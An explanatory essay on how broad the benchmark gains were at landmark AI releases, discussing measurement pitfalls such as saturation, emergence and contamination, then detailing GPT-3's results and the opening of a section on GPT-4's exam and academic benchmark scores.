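# How broad were the benchmark gains at landmark AI releases, from GPT-3 to reasoning models?

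## How to measure the breadth of a jump

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, translate, write code and do many other tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new ones every few months, and most are somewhat better than the last. People who follow the field remember OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), and the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, as leaps, when the technology seemed to improve at many things at once.

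Checking that memory requires measurements, which usually come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law, and the score is the share of correct answers. GSM8K has grade-school math problems, and SWE-bench Verified has real software bugs that a model must fix.

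A release sets a frontier record on a benchmark when it scores higher than every earlier release, even if only by half a point. A broad jump requires much more. A single release, or a cluster within a few months, must raise scores on most evaluations in several unrelated fields well above their earlier trends. When scores on law questions, arithmetic and programming all improve together, a natural explanation is a common shock, meaning one cause that affects many evaluations, though separate gains can also happen to coincide.

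The same improvement can look like a leap on one benchmark and like ordinary progress on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group combines many benchmarks into one capability index, gives an example. ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code) are equally hard overall, since a model at about 145 on the index should score roughly 50% on either. Yet a rise from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

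How abruptly a benchmark score rises depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, models fail nearly all of them until they are good enough, and then soon pass nearly all of them. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the score rises gradually. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the tradeoff: a narrow range of difficulty gives high sensitivity around one level and almost none elsewhere, while a wide range gives some sensitivity everywhere but noisier results, because few questions are at any one level.

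### Four questions

A claim that a release was broad needs an answer to each of these:

1. How many evaluations cover both the new model and an earlier one, and which earlier model is it?
2. On what share of those evaluations did the score rise?
3. How large were the gains?
4. How did the gains spread over fields: knowledge, language, mathematics, coding, science, writing, and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job over many steps?

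The choice of earlier model can change how large a jump appears. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, is 0.27 units above the company's Claude 2.0, which is about half a year of progress at the frontier rate. It is only 0.07 units, or less than two months of progress, above GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

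Even "the developer's previous model" can be ambiguous. OpenAI had two lines of models in 2025, and GPT-5 leads GPT-4.5 from one by 0.56 units and o3 from the other by 0.14. Both comparisons are valid. Comparing a release with the developer's last model of the same kind better shows what a new method or a bigger training run achieved. Comparing it with the best model from any developer shows whether the frontier moved. The same release can show a large gain by one standard and a very small one by the other.

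The share of benchmarks on which scores rose is the easiest measure to calculate, but also the easiest to inflate. The AIME, a mathematics contest that developers often use as a benchmark, has only 15 problems per paper, so one lucky answer raises the score by almost seven points. MATH-500 is a subset of the older MATH benchmark, so a tally that includes both counts one improvement twice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method, where splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. A high count can also hide how few fields improved, since ten gains in mathematics and one in coding cover only two fields.

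The spread of gains across fields matters most for reasoning models because developers train them on verifiable tasks, which are tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer or code with tests. A developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text, has it attempt a very large number of these tasks, and uses reinforcement learning to make the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers more likely. The resulting model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

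Gains in mathematics and coding are expected from that kind of training, so gains in writing or general knowledge are stronger evidence of breadth.

### The size of a gain

Percentage points are a poor measure of a gain's size near the ends of a scale. A model that improves from 50% to 60% gains ten points, while one that improves from 90% to 95% gains five but halves its errors.

The log-odds gain deals with this. If p is the share of tasks solved, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the number of successes per failure, and the gain is the change in log-odds. A rise from 50% to 60% takes the number of successes per failure from 1 to 1.5, a gain of ln 1.5 − ln 1 = 0.41. A rise from 90% to 95% takes it from 9 to 19, a gain of ln 19 − ln 9 = 0.75, so the five-point rise is larger than the ten-point rise on this measure.

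Log-odds gains can mislead at both ends of the scale. Going from 1% to 2% is a log-odds gain of 0.70, but on a test of 100 questions it is only one more correct answer. Near the top, the problem is errors in the answer key. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that rises from 90% to 94% has made nearly all the improvement possible, but the log-odds gain won't show this.

Guessing also distorts low scores. Random guessing gets 25% on average on a four-option test, so a raw score of 40% means the model could answer about a fifth of the questions without guessing, and 55% means about two fifths. The log-odds gain between those scores is 0.61 before correcting for guessing and 0.98 after.

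### Floors and saturation

When a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for two models, no arithmetic can recover the difference between them from their scores. Ho and colleagues give an example of each case. OpenAI's original GPT and its much better successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

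A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error expected in that gap. A value near 1 means that the differences among the top five models are within statistical error. For a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%, the index is about 0.86, partly because the method deliberately discounts test size and treats 400 questions as if they were 20.

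By this standard 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones.

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are tied but score well below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark can start separating models again when a new kind of model arrives, and they give reasoning models as an example. Stagnant benchmarks are therefore a good place to look for a jump, while saturated ones have too little room left to show one.

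Scores on tests that are far too easy or far too hard cannot rise much, so including either kind makes a broad jump look narrower than it would on a well-chosen set of benchmarks.

### Emergent abilities and the "mirage" reply

Scoring rules can also create the appearance of a leap. The best-known dispute about this began with a 2022 paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. On a graph of performance against the computing power used in training, the curve stays flat at chance level and then rises sharply.

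Models in the GPT-3 family scored near zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10 billion parameters or fewer, but much better at 70 to 280 billion. Since MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, this looks very much like a sudden, broad gain.

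*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparently sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. Suppose a model is given a sum whose answer has five digits, and gets each digit right with probability q. If errors are independent and only a perfect answer counts, the model passes with probability q⁵. As q rises in even steps from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the score rises from 8% to 17%, 33% and 59%, so steady improvement on each digit appears as a sharp upward bend in the chart.

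They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens (fragments of text) in the same answers, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be slightly above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

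This settles much about the shape of the curves but less about whether the abilities matter, since a program with one wrong line may not run and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that counting wrong tokens gives credit to wrong answers that resemble the right one. It also objects to the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to flag sudden gains, because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold, even though most people would call that a jump.

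Later experiments have complicated both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes and plotted their scores on 12 datasets against training loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Scores on eight datasets improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The same threshold appeared when they repeated the analysis for MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark using measures that give partial credit.

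This is the most suggestive result about breadth in the dispute. Scores on exam knowledge and mathematics, in two languages, began to rise sharply at the same point, as we would expect from a common shock on a small scale. But two thirds of the datasets showed no threshold.

Chance also affects whether a jump appears. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting point. At middling sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not, and the proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. Anyone who trains one model per size, which is all anyone can afford at the frontier, will see a sudden jump when a run happens to land in the successful cluster. The clusters remained under a continuous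 measure of error, so all-or-nothing marking cannot be the only cause of such jumps.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar within single training runs. In models of up to 410 million parameters, skills such as continuing a repeated pattern appeared abruptly and at random points in training, just as the model learned which earlier tokens to use.

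These models are tiny by current standards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. Still, luck and harsh marking can both produce a jump on a single benchmark. Luck that affects each skill separately should mostly average out over twenty benchmarks in different fields, and rescoring with partial credit can show whether harsh marking produced the jump. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a gain is much harder to attribute to either cause if it appears across those benchmarks and remains after rescoring.

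### One scale for many benchmarks

Because benchmarks saturate and developers change them, no single test runs from GPT-3 to the present. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to join many short records into one long one. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks in it at 41. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, it assumes

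expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. A fitting procedure then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the published scores at once. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B make A and C comparable. Epoch AI uses only scores, not release dates or computing power, and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

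Under this formula, the log-odds of the expected score equal α(C − D), so the log-odds gain on a benchmark is the slope α times the gain in capability C. A ten-point gain on the index raises the log-odds by about 2.1 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and by 0.8 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Log-odds therefore correct for the compression of scores near 0% and 100% but not for differences in slope between benchmarks, which is a reason to compare a release's gain on a benchmark with earlier gains on that same benchmark.

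The ECI can't really measure breadth directly, because it is built on the assumption that one number describes a model. A release with a huge gain in mathematics and none elsewhere could end up with the same index value as a release with modest gains everywhere. The information about breadth is in the differences between a model's actual benchmark scores and the scores the index predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. They also concede that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

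Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these can reveal a one-off jump in one field, but not whether one field has progressed faster than another over the years, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace.

The other long-run measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but most of the tasks involve software, so a longer time horizon is mainly evidence about that field.

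The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. It is debatable how much this agreement validates either measure. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the vertical axes of progress charts, argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the ECI. It adds that the speed-up both measures show in 2024 may come from a shared flaw, since people design benchmarks with existing models in mind.

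### Missing scores and leaked questions

All of this depends on which scores are published, and the developer usually decides that. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the 52 reasoning benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for their models in official documents. Once a model family scored highly on a benchmark, developers tended to report it less often or drop it for later models in the family. For 27 of the 52 benchmarks, at least one family had passed 80%. Of the other 25 benchmarks, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025.

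The mix of fields also changed. After 2023 the three companies adopted many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and work with images, and none in commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension. Dropping saturated tests is sensible, but it means each release comes with a new list of tests, weighted towards the fields the developer cares about, on which scores have plenty of room to rise. Improvement on a high share of these tests is therefore weak evidence of breadth.

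Outside organisations seldom fill the gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), an audit of more than 100,000 published results, found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time.

*GardenBench* (2026) cites Google's first Gemini report, which listed a model's MMLU score as 71.8%, while outside researchers measured 65.2%. The discrepancy is 0.31 in log-odds, three quarters the size of a rise from 50% to 60%. Epoch AI tries to reduce the effect of such discrepancies by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer.

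Contamination is harder for outsiders to detect. Developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted, and a model trained on a benchmark question may recall the answer without being able to work it out. Training on paraphrases can do the same harm as training on exact copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and paraphrases. Such a check requires the training data, which the leading companies rarely share.

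It remains unclear how much of the recorded progress comes from test questions leaking into training data. Deveci and Ataman observe that scores often fall when a harder benchmark replaces an old one, but either contamination of the old test or the difficulty of the new one could explain the drop. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test questions private did little to delay saturation. This is evidence against leakage as the main cause, but it is weak because their sample had only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones. A firmer check is to compare a model's gain on an old public test with its gain on questions of similar difficulty written after its training data ended, such as a new year's AIME papers, because leakage can raise scores only on the old questions.

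## GPT-3 (2020): many tasks at once, few outright records

Until 2020, researchers who wanted a language model to do well on a benchmark usually fine-tuned it. They took a model already trained to predict text and trained it further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples of a single task. The resulting model did well on that task, but every new task needed a new dataset and more training. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could attempt many of these tasks without fine-tuning, though mostly not well. It correctly answered 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google.

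In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a much larger model would do better. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and called the largest GPT-3. It had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters at once. All eight models had almost the same design as GPT-2 and each trained on 300 billion tokens of text, so differences between them come mainly from size.

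The team tested the models on more than two dozen existing datasets, plus some tasks of its own, in three settings. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually between 10 and 100. The model's parameters stay fixed, so anything it learns from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt. Few-shot scores were usually the highest.

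One chart in the paper averages the results on 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy. The zero-shot average rises steadily with model size, and the few-shot average rises faster. Brown and colleagues rightly warn readers not to treat this chart as "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". It mixes tasks on which guessing scores zero with tasks on which guessing scores 50%. The paper also has only about 25 accuracy scores on established datasets, so many of the other benchmarks in the average must be tasks the team created. Ten of the team's tasks test arithmetic, so that one skill could count ten times.

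### Results by field

The separate scores, shown in the table below, are more informative. They are percentages, except that translation uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and QuAC and DROP use F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one. Fine-tuned systems held most of the earlier records.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result | 13-billion version | 1.3-billion version |
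|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4 | 68.0 | 81.3 | 57.0 |
| Completion | HellaSwag (likeliest ending) | 79.3 | 85.6 | 71.3 | 54.9 |
| Factual questions, no documents | TriviaQA | 71.2 | 68.0 | 57.5 | 32.1 |
| Factual questions, no documents | Natural Questions | 29.9 | 44.5 | 21.0 | 9.7 |
| Translation | Romanian to English | 39.5 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 29.2 |
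| Translation | English to German | 29.7 | 41.2 | 26.6 | 17.1 |
| Commonsense | PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.8 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 74.3 |
| Commonsense | ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.5 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| Reading comprehension | QuAC | 44.3 | 74.4 | 40.9 | 34.2 |
| Reading comprehension | DROP | 36.5 | 89.1 | 32.3 | 25.6 |
| Mixed language tasks | SuperGLUE average | 71.8 | 89.0 | 66.9 | 60.0 |
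| Inference | ANLI, round 1 | 36.8 | 73.8 | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| Arithmetic | Two-digit addition | 100.0 | none | 55.5 | 4.5 |
| Arithmetic | Three-digit addition | 80.4 | none | 8.4 | 0.6 |

The smaller versions of GPT-3 were tested on only the development sets of PIQA and SuperGLUE, which are public practice portions of the tests. On those sets, the full model scored 82.3 on PIQA and 73.2 on SuperGLUE.

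The paper compares GPT-3 with an earlier record 36 times, counting each translation direction, SuperGLUE task and ANLI round separately. GPT-3 was ahead in six of these comparisons: LAMBADA, TriviaQA, PIQA, French-to-English translation, German-to-English translation, and Penn Treebank, a collection of old newspaper text used to test next-word prediction.

Several of GPT-3's six records are weak. Brown and colleagues doubted both translation records because they did not know the translation literature well and the earlier scores looked uncompetitive. They marked the PIQA result with an asterisk because test examples may have leaked into the training data. On Penn Treebank, they compared GPT-3 only with other models that had not been trained on the task.

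That leaves LAMBADA and TriviaQA. GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, beating a fine-tuned system that could look up answers in 21 million documents. It also scored more than ten points above the best system that, like GPT-3, answered without looking anything up. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 beat the previous record by 18 points. Some of that gain came from the examples in the prompt, which show that the answer is always a single word, but GPT-3 also beat the record by eight points without any examples.

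GPT-3 also clearly failed on several benchmarks. On RACE, which uses English exams from Chinese schools, it scored 46.8% on the high-school questions, against a record of 90.0%. On QuAC, where the model answers a student's questions about a text, it fell 13 points short of a much older baseline. On the first two rounds of ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, it scored 36.8% and 34.0%, where random guessing scores about 33%. On WiC, a SuperGLUE task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

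Many of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design hurt its results on them, because it processes text in one direction only, while many of the fine-tuned systems used the words on both sides of each position. They thought this might matter most for tasks that involve looking back, or rereading a long passage before giving a short answer.

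Still, GPT-3 needed very few examples to get these results. On SuperGLUE, it saw 32 examples per task and averaged 71.8%. BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, averaged 69.0% after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. GPT-3 scored higher than BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks.

The paper has no coding benchmark, and its test of writing relied on human judges. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. A second experiment with articles of around 500 words also gave 52% for GPT-3. In longer passages, GPT-3 still tended to repeat or contradict itself.

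### The bug in the data filter

OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text, most of it from the web, for overlaps with the benchmarks used to test it and tried to remove them, but a bug in the filter left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much.

The team instead measured how much overlap with the training text had affected GPT-3's scores. For each benchmark, it discarded every question that shared a run of 13 words with that text, then scored GPT-3 again on the rest. The method was deliberately strict, and on a quarter of the benchmarks it flagged more than half the questions. Most scores barely changed. LAMBADA had substantial genuine overlap, yet the score on the clean questions was within half a point of the original.

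The filter flagged 29% of the PIQA questions, and GPT-3 scored three points lower without them. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the flagged questions were simply easier, but they could not prove it. They also found that the training text contained 132 of the 273 puzzles in Winograd, an older test of what a pronoun refers to. They dropped several benchmarks built from Wikipedia because GPT-3 had trained on almost all of their content.

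Leaked test problems can't explain GPT-3's arithmetic results. Only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems appeared in the training text, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests calculation more than recall. Overall the checks are reassuring, though the developer ran them on its own model.

### MMLU, four months later

In September 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) provided an outside test of GPT-3's breadth. It introduced MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and reported scores for GPT-3 and three smaller versions. The smaller versions, which the researchers took to have 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, about what it would get by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing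 the rest.

The gain reached every broad group of subjects. GPT-3 averaged 50.4% in the social sciences, 40.8% in the humanities and 36.7% in science and mathematics. Its scores on individual subjects ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), although most people learn elementary mathematics first. It was below expert level in all 57 subjects.

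Researchers later counted this jump at the largest size as an example of emergence, but size was not the only factor. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%, five points more than GPT-3. Even GPT-2 reached 32.4% after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Small models therefore had some of the knowledge the test required, and part of GPT-3's sudden rise on MMLU probably came from its ability to follow the test's format from a prompt.

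### Breadth depends on the comparison

GPT-3 was a wide advance over GPT-2. Its score rose from 4% to 29.9% on Natural Questions, and from 55 to 85 on CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage, where it came within six points of the record. Perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 35.8 to 20.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

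There are few direct comparisons with GPT-2, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is a reasonable stand-in because it is close to GPT-2 in size and design. The full model beat it on every row of the table, though by only four points on ANLI.

Compared with the specialised systems of the time, GPT-3 led on a few benchmarks, came close on several and was 40 or 50 points behind on others. For most tasks, fine-tuning a smaller model was still the way to get the best available score.

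A third comparison, among GPT-3's eight sizes, shows where the advance over GPT-2 came from. The parameter count grows tenfold from 1.3 to 13 billion, and slightly more than that from 13 to 175 billion. On most benchmarks, the second step didn't bring a larger gain than the first, as it should have if something special happened at the largest size. The log-odds gains for the first and second steps were 1.05 and 0.60 on TriviaQA, 0.71 and 0.43 on HellaSwag, and 0.30 and 0.30 on SuperGLUE.

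Three-digit addition went the other way, with 2.8 and then 3.8. MMLU and ANLI also moved mostly at the last step.

So on most tasks, GPT-3 scored about as well as the results of its smaller versions would suggest, or a little below. The two releases differed mainly in scale. If OpenAI had published the eight models one at a time over two years, the same results would have looked like steady progress.

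### The dispute over discontinuity

The first reactions to GPT-3 were cooler than its later reputation suggests. Within days of the paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and the paper disappointing. Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 had shown what very large models could do when few people knew it, and that GPT-3 repeated the point with bigger numbers and still did only moderately well on SuperGLUE.

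The blogger also doubted that few-shot prompting showed much learning. On SuperGLUE, the first example helped, but further ones added little. The arithmetic prompts held 50 solved problems, and the blogger questioned what the fiftieth could teach a model that already knew how to add. The blogger found the invented-word experiment most interesting, in which GPT-3 read a made-up word's definition and then used the word in a sentence, but the team had tried this only a handful of times.

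A commenter replied that on eight tasks, including arithmetic, ANLI and several parts of SuperGLUE, scores had stayed flat across the smaller models and then risen suddenly. This suggested that other flat curves might also rise with more scale. Most of those rises looked like noise to nostalgebraist.

Some of these gains are more certain than others. CB, a SuperGLUE task, has fewer than 60 questions in its development set, so its 16-point rise amounts to nine more correct answers. The arithmetic tests had 2,000 problems each, so noise can't explain a rise from 8% to 80%. On the third round of ANLI, the score rose from 34.5% to 40.2%, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so that rise was probably real too.

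Opinion changed once people could use the model. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the essayist gwern recalls that the paper first met with "much scoffing" at the cost of such moderate gains. Six months later, it had won a best-paper award, and samples from OpenAI's public interface had been impressing people for months. In a later review of the 2020 post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but withdrew the claim that the paper was uninteresting, and admitted assuming that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice. GPT-3 seems to have become famous as a leap more because of those months of use than because of its benchmark results.

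The argument resumed in late 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk theorist who expects abrupt jumps in what AI can do, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who expects progress to follow measurable trends. Another participant had charted Penn Treebank scores over the years and judged GPT-3 to be one or two years ahead of the trend, which is a jump but not a shocking one.

gwern answered that perplexity was the wrong thing to chart. A forecaster with a perfect perplexity curve could not have read off it when a model would start to learn from examples in its prompt, or when it would become useful enough to sell. gwern asked whether anyone in 2018 had predicted such abilities at a given size, and nobody could name a case. Yudkowsky agreed. The curves might stay smooth right up to some momentous event, he argued, and still give no warning, because nobody knows where on the curve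 the event lies.

Christiano thought this was a caricature, since people usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about rather than perplexity. To him, GPT-3 was news because trends had continued where sceptics expected them to break. He was willing to forecast benchmarks or revenue, and asked those who expected jumps to name a measurable quantity that would jump.

On benchmark scores, the evidence mostly favours Christiano. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2023), a series of posts begun in 2020, used the scores of all eight GPT-3 models to project how larger ones would do. Scores on most benchmarks rose smoothly, and at similar rates, as the models' error in predicting text fell. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found a similar pattern across 36 model sizes from 11 designs, spanning a 100,000-fold range of computing power.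 Overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench followed a fairly smooth S-shaped curve. Such a curve is steep in the middle, so a developer that goes straight from 13 to 175 billion parameters can get much of the gain in one step, which may be what happened with GPT-3 on MMLU.

Arithmetic and unscrambling words were exceptions in Finnveden's data. Scores on these tasks did not improve at first, then rose very fast. The way GPT-3 receives text may explain both. Its tokens average about 0.7 of a word, so it has to learn which letters or digits each token contains before it can rearrange or add them. If so, models that receive digits one at a time should improve more smoothly and succeed at smaller sizes.

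None of this answers gwern's complaint, because a smooth average doesn't show which abilities will come next. The case for a jump is also stronger when progress is measured over time than when it is measured against model size. OpenAI built a model ten times larger than its nearest rival sooner than earlier growth in model size implied, and gains that might have taken a year or two arrived together. But the estimate of one or two years is based on Penn Treebank alone. Most of GPT-3's other tests had no long record of scores from models without fine-tuning, so there was little earlier trend to compare its results with.

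## GPT-4 (2023): gains across exams, languages and academic tests

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, nearly three years after the GPT-3 paper. It tested GPT-4 on many of the same tests as GPT-3.5, the intermediate model behind the first version of ChatGPT. These comparisons make GPT-4's gains easier to measure than GPT-3's, but the causes are harder to identify because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

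### Exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 34 exams designed for people, from the US bar exam to sommelier theory tests. It used recent past papers and practice exams, and did not train the models specifically for them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 26 exams, the same on seven and worse on one.

The table groups the exams by field. AP exams follow college-level courses in US high schools and are graded from 1 to 5. The GRE is a graduate school admission test, and Leetcode is a site with programming exercises.

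| Field | Exams | Rose | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 2 | Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| Natural science | 6 | 5 | Biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 5 | AP Calculus BC | 1 | 4 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | Leetcode, easy problems (out of 41) | 12 | 31 |
| Economics | 2 | 2 | AP Macroeconomics | 2 | 5 |
| History, government and art | 4 | 2 | AP US Government | 4 | 5 |
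| Medicine and psychology | 2 | 1 | Medical self-assessment | 53% | 75% |
| Wine | 3 | 3 | Certified Sommelier | 58% | 86% |
| English language and writing | 5 | 2 | GRE Verbal (130 to 170) | 154 | 169 |

The ties in AP Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology mean little, because GPT-3.5 already had the top grade in all three. The models also tied in AP World History, where both got a 4 out of 5.

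The other three ties were all on English and writing exams. Both models scored 4 out of 6 on GRE Writing and only 2 out of 5 on both AP English Language and AP English Literature. GPT-4's low literature score came mostly from the essays, where it earned 39% of the marks, compared with 73% on the multiple-choice questions. But it earned over 90% of the marks on the written parts of the US and world history exams.

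GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 only on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest with 25 multiple-choice questions, where it got 30 points and GPT-3.5 got 36. Each correct answer is worth six points, so the difference is one question. GPT-4's five correct answers equal the average result of random guessing. On the AMC 12, the version for older students, GPT-4 scored 60, twice GPT-3.5's score.

The gain on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, also means little. GPT-4 was rated 392, up from 260 for GPT-3.5, but both ratings are in the bottom 5% of human competitors, and the models solved no problems in about half of the simulated contests.

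GPT-4's one unfair advantage was that it could see the images in the questions. This made little difference to the number of exams on which it beat GPT-3.5, since a version without image input still did better on 24 exams and tied on the other ten.

Many exam scores are too coarse to calculate a log-odds gain, but a few are shares of correct answers. Among these, the gain was 0.81 on a chemistry olympiad paper, 0.98 on the medical questions, and between 1.06 and 1.49 on the three wine tests. The GRE allows a comparison of verbal and mathematical skill, because OpenAI computed each score from the number of correct answers out of 40. Without images, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 from 24 to 35 correct on the verbal section and from 17 to 27 on the quantitative one, log-odds gains of 1.54 and 1.03. With so few questions, the larger verbal gain could be luck, but there is no sign here that mathematics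 improved more.

### Seven academic benchmarks

The academic benchmarks are larger and cover a narrower range of subjects. HumanEval has 164 short Python programming problems, and the other benchmarks appear above. The table is sorted by log-odds gain. Scores are percentages except on DROP, which gives partial credit, so its log-odds figures are approximate. "Best earlier system" includes systems that other researchers had tuned for that one benchmark.

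| Benchmark | Field | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in points | Log-odds gain | Best earlier system | GPT-4's log-odds lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 57.1 | 92.0 | 34.9 | 2.16 | 87.3 | 0.51 |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 85.2 | 96.3 | 11.1 | 1.51 | 86.5 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | 85.5 | 95.3 | 9.8 | 1.24 | 85.6 | 1.23 |
| MMLU | Knowledge, 57 subjects | 70.0 | 86.4 | 16.4 | 1.00 | 75.2 | 0.74 |
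| DROP | Reading comprehension | 64.1 | 80.9 | 16.8 | 0.86 | 88.4 | −0.59 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 48.1 | 67.0 | 18.9 | 0.78 | 65.8 | 0.05 |
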